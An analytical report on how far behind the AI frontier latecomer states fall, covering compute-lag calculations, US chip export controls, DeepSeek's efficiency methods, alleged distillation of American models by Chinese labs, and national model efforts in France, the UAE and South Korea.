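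Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given capability takes less compute each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, which also helps the leader.

Suppose a capability takes 100 units of compute to develop, and the leader has 100 units while the follower has 1. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the capability takes 10 units, still too many for the follower. After another tenfold gain, it takes 1 unit, and the follower can develop it. By then, the leader can do with its 100 units what would have taken 10,000 under the original methods. The follower has reached the old frontier, but the leader still has 100 times as much compute.

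How long does the follower wait? If its training compute is 1/100 of the leader's and stays flat, it needs a hundredfold gain in efficiency to reach today's frontier. At an annual gain of g, that takes ln(100) / ln(g) years:

| Efficiency gain per year | Years to reach today's frontier |
|---|---|
| 1.3x (small runs, 2012–2023) | 17 |
| 3x | 4.2 |
| 6x | 2.6 |
| 16x | 1.7 |
| 60x | 1.1 |

The top row is too pessimistic for a state with a real data centre, and it ignores improvements in data. The bottom row depends on outliers and on other developers' teacher models. The whole table describes today's frontier, which will have advanced by the time a latecomer reaches that level.

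Lag needs a different calculation. Let R be the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's, and G the yearly growth of the leader's effective compute. The leader had the follower's present level when its own was R times smaller than now, so

lag = ln(R) / ln(G)

If efficiency improves 3x a year and both sides increase their training compute 5x a year, G is 15. With R at 100, the lag is ln(100) / ln(15), or 1.7 years, and it stays there because R doesn't change. A fifteenfold shortfall gives a lag of one year, so on these assumptions a state that trains without help needs at least a fifteenth of the leader's effective compute to be near-frontier.

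The fit by Ho and colleagues gives a similar result. A hundredfold difference in compute corresponds to 0.168 × ln(100), or 0.77 units on their scale. The frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year, so the follower is 1.4 years behind.

To stay 1.7 years behind, the follower has to match the leader's fivefold annual growth in training compute, which means using 125 times as much after three years. If the follower's compute stays flat while the leader's keeps growing fivefold a year, the lag increases by about seven months every year, and by the time the follower reaches today's frontier it is 4.2 years behind. The gap closes only if the follower's compute grows faster than the leader's. If the leader slowed to 2x a year and the follower continued at 5x, a hundredfold shortfall in compute would disappear in about five years.

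The same formula can convert a lag into a shortfall in effective compute. At 15x a year, a four-month lag corresponds to a shortfall of 15^(1/3), or about 2.5-fold. The eight months that private tests suggest would correspond to about 6-fold. Both are small compared with the differences in how many chips countries own. A follower with that lag either has more training compute than outsiders assume or makes up for the shortage with distillation and better methods, as DeepSeek-V3's low training cost suggested.

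### What the lag formula leaves out

The formula assumes that both sides use equally efficient methods. If the leader has secret methods that cut compute needs by a factor of 3, a hundredfold compute shortfall effectively becomes three-hundredfold, and the lag rises from 1.7 years to 2.1. The lag is the same if efficiency improves 3x a year and the follower learns every new method a year late.

Mertens and colleagues tried to measure the effect of developers' secret methods. They predicted each model's score on one broad exam from its training compute, release date and developer, and treated the developer's contribution to the prediction as "secret sauce". Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score. But for the best models, compute explained 80% to 90% of the result. The top model's training compute grew by a factor of about 5,000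 over the period, a far larger factor than any difference in methods.

At the frontier, a leader's secrets therefore seem to matter less than its chips, but methods matter much more below it. Among the major developers, the training compute of the smallest model to pass a low threshold on the exam fell 50-fold, which is encouraging for a state that would be satisfied with an older level of capability.

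But their data end in March 2025, before reinforcement learning took up so much of developers' compute, and they estimate each model's compute from its parameters and pretraining tokens alone. "Secret sauce" also covers anything else specific to a developer, including its teacher models. Among the same company's models, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, so a state that copied a leader's general approach could still do far worse than the leader.

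The formula also counts only the training run and ignores staff and data. A state with a hundredth of the leader's total compute needs some of its chips for experiments and users, so it may not be able to put a hundredth of the leader's training compute into one run. But the formula also leaves out downloaded models, which can bring a state to a few months behind the frontier regardless of its own training compute.

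### Do diminishing returns close the gap?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that models trained on small, fixed budgets will eventually come close to the best. Each further increase in compute reduces prediction error by less, so a leader gains less and less by spending more. Meanwhile, cheaper chips and better methods keep improving the model a small developer can train on the same budget.

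MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes its main comparison, between two developers that start with $1,000 each. One keeps that budget, and the other increases it 3.6x a year. For both, compute per dollar doubles every two years as chips improve, and better methods double effective compute every eight months. Effective compute therefore grows about 4x a year for the fixed budget and 14.4x for the growing one.

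The table illustrates this, assuming that error falls in proportion to compute^−0.154, an exponent from an influential 2022 study of scaling. The error shown includes only the part that training can remove, and it starts at 1.

| Year | Error, fixed budget | Error, growing budget | Difference | Lag of the fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1.4 years |
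| 10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 7.2 years |

The difference in error peaks after about three years and then shrinks, as the paper predicts. But the lag grows by almost six months every year, so after two years the fixed-budget model is no longer near-frontier by the twelve-month standard. The argument, even if correct, is therefore useful to a state that only cares how well its model works, but not to one that wants to keep pace.

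Even then, the answer depends on how performance is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the three original authors and two colleagues, proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%. On a measure without a limit, and with reasonably steady growth, the gap closes only if the measure rises more slowly than log(log(compute)), which is extremely slow. A measure that rises with log(compute), as the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly does, rises too fast for the gap to close, so a developer with a fixed budget falls further behind on it every year.

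The same model can look close or far behind depending on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the training compute. A leader with 100 times the follower's compute therefore makes about half as many mistakes. If the follower gets 99% of steps right, the leader gets 99.5%, so the two look nearly equal. But on a 200-step task with no chance to correct mistakes, the follower succeeds 13% of the time and the leader 37%.

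A health ministry that uses a model to summarise medical records may reach a point where a better model adds little. A military or trading firm won't reach that point, because its model has to beat a rival's. The MIT brief concedes that a small advantage can be decisive in such contests. It also concedes that its argument may not hold for models that learn from synthetic data rather than from imitating people, and leading developers already rely heavily on synthetic data.

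Two of the argument's other assumptions are doubtful for latecomer states in particular. The first is that the small developer gets the same improvement in chips as the leader, which export controls are designed to prevent. Without that improvement, the fixed budget's effective compute grows about 2.8x a year instead of 4x. The second is that new methods reach everyone at once and help small runs as much as large ones. Experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues count against the claim that small runs benefit equally.

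### If AI speeds up the leaders' research

Algorithmic efficiency may help latecomers less if AI systems soon do much of the research that produces it. The leaders have the best systems and the most chips to run them on, so they could then improve their methods much faster than 3x a year and keep the results secret.

If the leader's methods start improving 10x a year while the follower's continue at 3x, and both still increase their compute fivefold a year, the shortfall grows well before the lag does. With a hundredfold shortfall at the start, the lag formula gives a lag of 1.7 years that stays constant for the next 1.7 years, because the follower is still passing through levels the leader reached before the acceleration. Over the same period the shortfall grows to about 770-fold. The lag begins to rise only after that, by about four months a year, so a state that tracked only its lag would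 notice the problem late.

Rapid algorithmic progress hurts followers when leaders keep the new methods secret. If the methods instead spread to everyone, both sides' effective compute would grow 50-fold a year, the shortfall would stay at 100-fold, and the lag would fall to 1.2 years.

This kind of acceleration depends partly on the returns to research. If doubling all the research done so far more than doubles efficiency, AI systems that improve AI research could set off a feedback loop that keeps getting faster. Epoch AI reports that existing estimates of the returns fall on both sides of that threshold. Many are based on efficiency rising 3x a year. If the true rate is nearer 10x, past research was more productive than those estimates imply, and runaway acceleration is more likely.

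But if much of the measured progress came from larger training runs, research contributed less to it, and more research without more chips would achieve less. The Epoch AI essay concludes that a runaway acceleration is less likely than its author previously thought, but doesn't rule it out. He gives roughly a 15% chance that efficiency will improve 100,000-fold in a single year.

The need for data could also slow AI progress, because AI systems may need millions of recorded examples of people doing each kind of work, which could take years to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) looked for such obstacles and concluded that they would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

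The lags measured in 2026 don't yet show leaders pulling away, but an acceleration takes time to appear in a lag. It would appear sooner in Epoch AI's average capability gap, which grew by only one point, well within the uncertainty.

Latecomer states can also use AI systems to do AI research. An open-weight model four to eight months behind the frontier could write code and run experiments for a national laboratory. The laboratory would still need chips for the experiments, and it would need the most chips to test ideas that work only in large training runs.

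## How Chinese laboratories stayed close under export controls

In 2026, the best Chinese models were still less than a year behind the best American ones on broad measures, even though Chinese laboratories have had worse access to chips since 2022. A developer whose effective compute grows more slowly than the leaders' should fall steadily further behind, so China is the best available evidence of how far the three routes can take a latecomer short of compute, although some of its strengths are hard to copy.

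### The chip controls from 2022 to mid-2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first controls on October 7, 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and the machines that make chips, according to BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips, which it could sell in China without a licence.

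BIS closed that gap on October 17, 2023 by changing the technical limits that decide which chips need a licence. The same rule also added a licence requirement for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *more products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. By then Chinese companies had been able to buy H800s legally for several months.

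The next major tightening, in December 2024, affected chips made in China. Covington's *US department of commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing* (2024) lists new controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Without this memory, a chip is idle much of the time because data reaches it too slowly.

Washington also loosened the rules at times. Since January 15, 2026, BIS has judged applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The rule in the Federal Register requires an independent laboratory to check every shipment before it leaves the United States. Applicants must also list any remote users in China or with Chinese parent companies.

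Renting chips abroad was the largest gap in the export controls. In the early 2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not buy these chips but apparently could rent time on them in foreign data centres. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this covered renting. BIS guidance in May 2026 repeated the licence requirement without clarifying this point (BIS, 2026).

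### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, more than two years after the first export controls. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model's full training took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, which it prices at an assumed rental rate of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
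| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so this was about 57 days of work. The dollar figure is hypothetical, because DeepSeek describes the cluster as its own but calculated the figure by multiplying the hours by a rental price.

DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 covers only the official training of the final model. The company says it excludes earlier research and test runs on designs, methods and data. It also leaves out salaries and chip purchases. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, or eleven times the training figure, before networking and buildings. The figure omits the cost of training a model in DeepSeek's own R1 series, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning in post-training. The 5,000 GPU-hours counted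 for post-training are too few to have included training that model.

A state that budgeted $5.6 million to repeat V3 would therefore run out of money long before the final run. The figure is still a fair measure of that run's cost, though some people have doubted it. Sanderson and colleagues compare the run with Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, which have faster links than the chips DeepSeek used.

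Those two totals allow a rough check of DeepSeek's claim. By the rule of thumb for training compute, V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so each chip completed about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The same calculation for Llama, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, gives almost exactly the same speed. DeepSeek's claim therefore doesn't imply that its chips ran implausibly fast.

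Comparisons with GPT-4 make DeepSeek's V3 look more exceptional than it was, because GPT-4 came out 21 months earlier. *LLMs4All* (2025) contrasts V3's training cost of $5.6 million with estimates of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4. If better methods cut compute needs threefold a year, matching GPT-4 in December 2024 should have taken about a seventh of its compute, and V3 used about a sixth. V3 was also a much better model than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat the threefold trend. Its lead would be smaller against faster estimates of algorithmic progress.

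### How DeepSeek saved compute

V3 used one-eleventh as many GPU-hours as Llama, mostly because of its mixture-of-experts design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion, so V3 needs one-eleventh of the computation per token.

Estimates of the general efficiency advantage of mixture-of-experts designs range from 2x to about 7x, so these designs explain only part of the elevenfold difference. The remaining factor of 1.6 to 5.5 must have come from better training text, other design improvements, or Meta's choice of a model that used a lot of compute for its level of ability.

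V3's design spreads its experts across different chips, so the chips constantly have to send each other data. The H800's slow links made these transfers take longer, and DeepSeek found that communication took about as long as computation. If the chips had computed and communicated in turn, they would have spent about half their time waiting for data.

DeepSeek's remedy, a schedule called DualPipe, splits the work into small pieces and computes one piece while the data for another is in transit. It feeds batches of text into the model's layers from both ends at once, which reduces idle time for the chips at either end. DeepSeek also sent each token to at most four servers, since links between servers were about a third as fast as those inside a server. It reserved 20 of the processing units on each chip for moving data.

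Uneven demand for experts causes another kind of waste. If too many tokens go to the same few experts, the chips that hold the others sit mostly idle. Developers usually add a penalty for this imbalance during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustment to each expert's selection score, and after every training step lowered the adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The adjustment affects which experts the model picks, but not how much weight each expert's output gets.

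V3 also did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed of 16-bit arithmetic. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range, so one unusually large value can reduce the precision of the others scaled with it. To limit this, DeepSeek gave each small group of values its own scaling factor. It also regularly moved partial sums to more precise storage, because the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up the results of 8-bit multiplications. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error in 16-bit training.

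This engineering got an H800 to do about as much useful work per hour as one of Meta's H100s, despite slower links between chips and a model design that needs much more communication. A state limited to inferior chips would need engineers who can program them at this level, while one with unrestricted H100s could skip some of the work.

### From R1 to the models of 2026

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. *LLMs4All* rates its reasoning as equal to that of OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier.

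V4 followed in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token, and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. That implies about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the pretraining compute of V3, which was released 16 months earlier. If the leaders' training compute grew fivefold a year, as the lag calculation assumes, it would have grown eight- or ninefold over the same period. With nothing else changed, DeepSeek's lag would have grown by almost five months.

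DeepSeek's lag seems to have increased by less than its shortage of compute would suggest. V3 was roughly level with models from May and June 2024, which put it six or seven months behind. DeepSeek's own estimate for V4-Pro on reasoning tests is three to six months, and CAISI's broader estimate is about eight. These figures come from different tests, and American companies may also have increased their pretraining compute more slowly than fivefold as they moved effort to reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek probably made up for some of that shortage in other ways.

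Chinese laboratories stayed close partly by reducing the computation and memory needed for inference. When working with a million tokens of text, DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 27% of the computation per new token that the previous model, V3.2, needed, and 10% of the memory to store its record of the text. These savings also help during reinforcement learning, when a model has to generate a very large number of attempts.

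Moonshot and Zhipu also stayed close to the frontier, with Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. On November 23 Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Zhipu claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

### The tightening of November 2026

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addressed the renting of advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence to supply these chips for any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. BIS also now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered rented chips.

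The threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them would take about four months to repeat V3's pretraining and just over a year to repeat V4-Pro's. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to fine-tune a model or run experiments, but not enough to pretrain a new flagship on a competitive schedule.

Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get permission. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that BIS will decide each case individually. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American companies.

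Within a week Reuters reported delays. Its report, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites people familiar with the companies who say Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. One of them said that American safeguards against distillation were part of the cause and that the new rule could push the release into 2027. Tom's Hardware attributed the delay to a shortage of chips. A shortage caused by the new rule may explain later delays, but it can hardly explain most of this one, because the rule took effect on November 19, in the month the model was due, and gave existing services 90 days to get licences.

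Moonshot may be hit harder. A person who knows its operations said it rents its training chips, mostly abroad. If it lost all its foreign computing, the usual six months between major releases could stretch to twelve or more, and Kimi K4 might not arrive until about mid-2027.

A slower release schedule lets the lag grow longer between models. Suppose each new Kimi model comes out five months behind the frontier. If Moonshot releases one every six months, the lag peaks at eleven months and its latest model is always near-frontier. If it releases one every twelve months, the lag peaks at seventeen months and its latest model is near-frontier for only seven months of the year.

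### Where the chips came from

The simplest explanation for China's progress is that its laboratories had more good chips than the controls were meant to allow. The clearest case is V3, which DeepSeek trained on chips that Nvidia had designed for sale in China. It is unclear how many such chips Chinese companies still hold. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that China's ability to train larger models will depend partly on how much computing power developers can still get from their existing Nvidia chips.

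The evidence for renting is stronger for some companies than for others. Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on foreign data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware. In November Moonshot reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If the forecast of a doubled release interval is right, and training time sets that interval, Moonshot gets at least half of its training capacity abroad.

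Chinese-made chips have contributed less to the progress so far. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a method for hiding the time chips spend communicating, which DeepSeek tested on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The method sped up ordinary use of the model by a factor of 1.5 to 1.73 over strong alternatives. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training the V4 models on a large Huawei system. Neither paper shows that anyone has pretrained a leading model on Huawei chips alone.

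Huawei's hardware is also well behind. Tom's Hardware compares its upcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200:

| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin R200 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-precision operations per second | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 3.5–5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Speed of reading memory | 4 TB/s | 19–22 TB/s |

By these numbers, it would take about 18 Huawei chips to match one Rubin at the heavy arithmetic that pretraining mostly consists of, not counting the extra communication between chips. The speed of running a finished model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, and five Huawei chips would match one Rubin at that. China can therefore use its own chips to run models for customers and reserve its Nvidia chips for training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the shift to Chinese chips to widen the gap with American models in the near term but make China less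 vulnerable to foreign restrictions later.

### Engineers and published research

Talent is the explanation with the most visible evidence. DualPipe and the 8-bit training method were difficult to engineer, and DeepSeek published enough detail for others to examine them. Hindustan Times reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers, as measured by papers at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, are of Chinese origin. But many of them work in the United States, so the figure is a better measure of China's universities and recruiting pool than of its laboratories' current staff.

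Those engineers also built heavily on other people's work. V4 is still a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its method of predicting several tokens at once comes partly from work at Meta. To train V4, DeepSeek used Muon, a published method that adjusts parameters more efficiently than the older standard, following a version that Moonshot had adapted for large models. V4's links between layers extend work from ByteDance.

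Some of this exchange takes place among Chinese laboratories, so each one saves money by not repeating some of the experiments that others have run. Laboratories everywhere else, including in the United States, can read the same papers. Published research can therefore explain how Chinese laboratories reached a high level, but it can't by itself explain why they did so much better than laboratories in other countries with the same access.

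Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been an obstacle, but bans on chip shipments were. They still conclude from DeepSeek's V3 model that hardware controls can't completely prevent a targeted country from building near-frontier models. This seems right for the controls of 2022 to 2024, under which DeepSeek could legally obtain 2,048 capable chips. V3 is weaker evidence of what stricter controls would do.

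### The alleged distillation campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of violating its terms by conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The numbers were much larger by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, 23 million to Moonshot and 12.1 million to DeepSeek. The report covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but each company's count covers a different period, so the counts don't show which company was collecting fastest. Adding them to the February figures might also count some exchanges twice.

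The February count of DeepSeek's alleged exchanges with Claude is small. DeepSeek had used about 800,000 samples from its own R1 to train its small models, more than five times that count. By that standard, twelve million exchanges would be a substantial collection if most of them were used for training.

Outsiders can't tell whether Chinese laboratories distilled Anthropic's models. Programmers who use AI agents send a request for almost every step of their work. If 20,000 engineers at a large company each sent 70 requests a day in ordinary work, they would generate 154 million exchanges in 110 working days, about the number Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Anthropic says it found distillation, but only it has the records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It also has a political interest in the allegations, because it has long supported export controls and argues that distillation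 explains away much of the apparent evidence against them.

The companies have said little in response. In July Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to its design, not distillation. Moonshot said this before the September report, and the company could have collected Claude's answers even if K3's gains came from those changes. Neither Moonshot nor Zhipu, which Anthropic also accused in September, immediately answered Reuters's request for comment in November.

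The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic, which Reuters found by reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

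These documents are stronger evidence than an accusation because the researchers reported their own methods. They establish that distilling American models is common in China and has spread from universities to companies. But they mainly concern small models and specialised skills. Ten thousand examples can't explain the performance of a flagship model, and the documents don't show how much American output went into V4, GLM-5.3 or K3.

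Government policy is similarly ambiguous. In January eight Chinese agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that encourages distillation but does not tell companies to distil American models. When US officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

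### How much did distillation contribute?

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three quantified distillation's contribution. The US government was considering sanctions over distillation at the time, and people close to the developers have reason to credit the developers' own work.

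Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that without distillation the gap, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15x a year, removing three to six months of lag is equivalent to a two- to fourfold increase in training compute, which is a large benefit for a company that can't buy more chips.

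Khan's estimate also implies that without distillation, Chinese models would be up to about twelve months behind, so most would still be near-frontier. If he is right, the official's claim is too strong. A laboratory with a hundredth of the leaders' effective compute would be about 1.7 years behind, so the other factors would have to account for a large part of China's progress. But if the current lag is eight to ten months, as private tests suggest, almost doubling it would put Chinese models well outside the threshold.

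ByteDance comes closest to a real experiment on the effect of distillation, since its founder gave up the practice and accepted that the company was falling behind as a result. The admission is damaging to the company, which makes it somewhat more credible. But the public account is a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase of remarks to staff, and nobody has published measurements of ByteDance's lag before and after the decision. The company may also have changed its chips, staff or priorities in the same period. Unlike Moonshot or Zhipu, it earns enough from its other businesses to tolerate weaker models. Even a company that gives up distillation may still benefit from it indirectly, because the web text it trains on contains many answers from American models.

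Resemblance between models is weak evidence of deliberate distillation. Hindustan Times notes that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but pretraining on web pages full of copied chatbot conversations would also produce that.

The delays of late 2026 don't settle the question, because more than one thing changed. Anthropic announced its stronger safeguards in October, and the computing rule followed five weeks later. The developers also adapted. One of Reuters's sources said that Moonshot had switched to distilling models from Google and Meta when Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. If Moonshot keeps its pace over the next year, it could be because distillation matters little or because the company found other models to distill.

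Chan suggests a way to tell the effects of the two restrictions apart. Losing access to American models should first slow the smaller updates that depend on post-training, while losing computing power should delay flagship models that need a new pretraining run. If minor releases slow down before February 2027 while pretraining continues, the loss of distillation is the more likely cause. This would be useful evidence, although companies also delay releases for ordinary reasons.

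A clean test would start with two copies of the same pretrained model. One team would post-train the first copy on a foreign teacher model's answers. A second team, with the same compute and equally good staff, would post-train the other copy using only human examples, the model's own attempts and automatic checkers. Testers would then compare the models on private tasks and measure how much extra compute the second needed to catch up. The model would have to be V4's size, because results from small models may not carry over. Its pretraining text would have to date from before chatbots became common, or have their answers filtered out, so that the second copy hadn't already learned from the teacher.

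A Chinese laboratory could run such a test but would have little reason to publish the result. American companies could run it with their own models as teachers. OpenAI's study of reasoning traces came close, but both of its student models learned from the teacher, so it measured the value of training on more of the teacher's output rather than of having a teacher at all.

### Advantages that most latecomers lack

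Even under the controls, China had three times as much AI compute as the European Union. It also has a chip industry that can supply part of its needs, though inefficiently. A smaller latecomer would probably have no comparable domestic supplier to turn to if the United States stopped selling it chips.

China's internal competition is another strength. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba, ByteDance and MiniMax can learn from one another's papers and models, and a failed training run at one company doesn't end the national effort, as it could in a state that put all its money into one laboratory. The Chinese companies also had years of practice. DeepSeek, for example, had tried two of V3's main design choices on V2. A newcomer would have to gain that experience while the leading models kept improving.

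Large internet companies supply money and customers. ByteDance can pay for research out of its other businesses while its models are behind. In most countries the government would have to provide that support, and keep providing it over several budgets and perhaps a change of ruling party.

China also has unusual bargaining power. Its government can put chips on the agenda of a summit with the American president, and the United States has eased some controls while tightening others. American officials have threatened sanctions over distillation for months. A small state whose national laboratory faced a similar accusation would have much less to threaten in return, and its government might depend on software from the same American companies whose models the laboratory was accused of distilling.

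Unlike China, most latecomers can still buy advanced chips. A state with money and friendly relations with Washington could skip much of the work DeepSeek did to cope with slow links between chips. But access can change quickly. Until November 2026, Brazil and Indonesia were outside the licensing rules that applied to China. Suppliers now need a licence to sell advanced chips to a national laboratory in either country, but not to a qualifying American company building a data centre there.

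## What other latecomer states have built

At least one country besides the United States and China has produced near-frontier models by the twelve-month standard. Mistral, a private French company, did so in 2024 and again in 2025. South Korea may have done so in August 2026, but the public scores of its best model aren't enough to calculate its lag behind the frontier. A university in the United Arab Emirates claims, based on its own test scores, results that would also qualify, mainly in mathematics.

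Instead of building its own model, a state can more easily host the best downloadable one, which in early 2026 was on average four months behind the frontier by Epoch AI's measure. A national model that lags further behind may still be worth building for local languages, confidentiality or independence, but it doesn't bring the state closer to the frontier.

### How much each effort borrows

Some laboratories train every parameter themselves, others train foreign weights further, and others only host a finished foreign model. Many national projects combine these approaches. One example is South Korea's "AI for Everyone", a set of free public services due on December 15, 2026. According to IT之家's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*, each of the three company groups behind it must handle at least half of its use with its own models, designed and trained in Korea, and at least another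 30% with other Korean companies' models. Foreign models can handle at most 20%, and the government won't pay for that part.

The table covers the cases with usable figures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the Artificial Analysis index (AA) use different scales, so their scores can't be compared.

| State and model | Starting point | Parameters | Training compute or chips | Release | Independent score | Lag at release |
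|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Mistral Large 2 | From scratch | | 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations | July 2024 | ECI 127.5 | 3.5 months |
| France, Mistral Medium 3 | | | | May 2025 | ECI 135.3 | Almost 8 months |
| UAE, K2 Think | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, all by Alibaba, plus further training | September 2025 | | |
| South Korea, K-EXAONE 2.0 | From scratch | 750 billion | | July 2026 | AA 31 | |
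| South Korea, Motif 3 | From scratch | 314 billion, 13.2 billion per token | About 10²⁴ operations, on Nvidia B200s | August 2026 | AA 47 | |

### Mistral kept up, then slipped

Mistral released Large 2 on July 24, 2024. It scored 127.5 in Epoch AI's data, almost the same as the April version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 127.6, so the lag was three and a half months. It could be longer, because an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, has no score. By May 2025, when Mistral released Medium 3, the lag had grown to almost eight months, counted from OpenAI's o1-preview. The capability gap with the frontier grew faster, from 2.5 points to about 12, because OpenAI's reasoning models had raised the frontier quickly in between.

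Mistral's lags in that period look much like China's. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023. But DeepSeek was improving faster than Mistral. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025, over four points more than Mistral's Medium 3 scored that May.

Mistral can buy Nvidia's chips freely, and a shortage of compute doesn't explain the difference between its models and DeepSeek's. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 took as much training compute as GPT-4 had sixteen months earlier, but it scored less than two points higher than GPT-4. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 with under a sixth of that compute. The scores are uncertain by several points and Mistral's compute figure is an estimate, but error is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. In 2024 Mistral seems to have gained much less from algorithmic efficiency than DeepSeek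 did.

Both scores are too old to show where Mistral stands in late 2026.

### K2 Think and the base model it inherited

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi built K2 Think from a Qwen2.5 base model, which Alibaba had released a year earlier. The university trained the model on long worked solutions and added methods that use more computation for each answer.

Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain its 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Repeating that would have taken 500 chips almost seven months, with each chip completing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The university avoided this computation, and the work of gathering and cleaning the text, by downloading the model.

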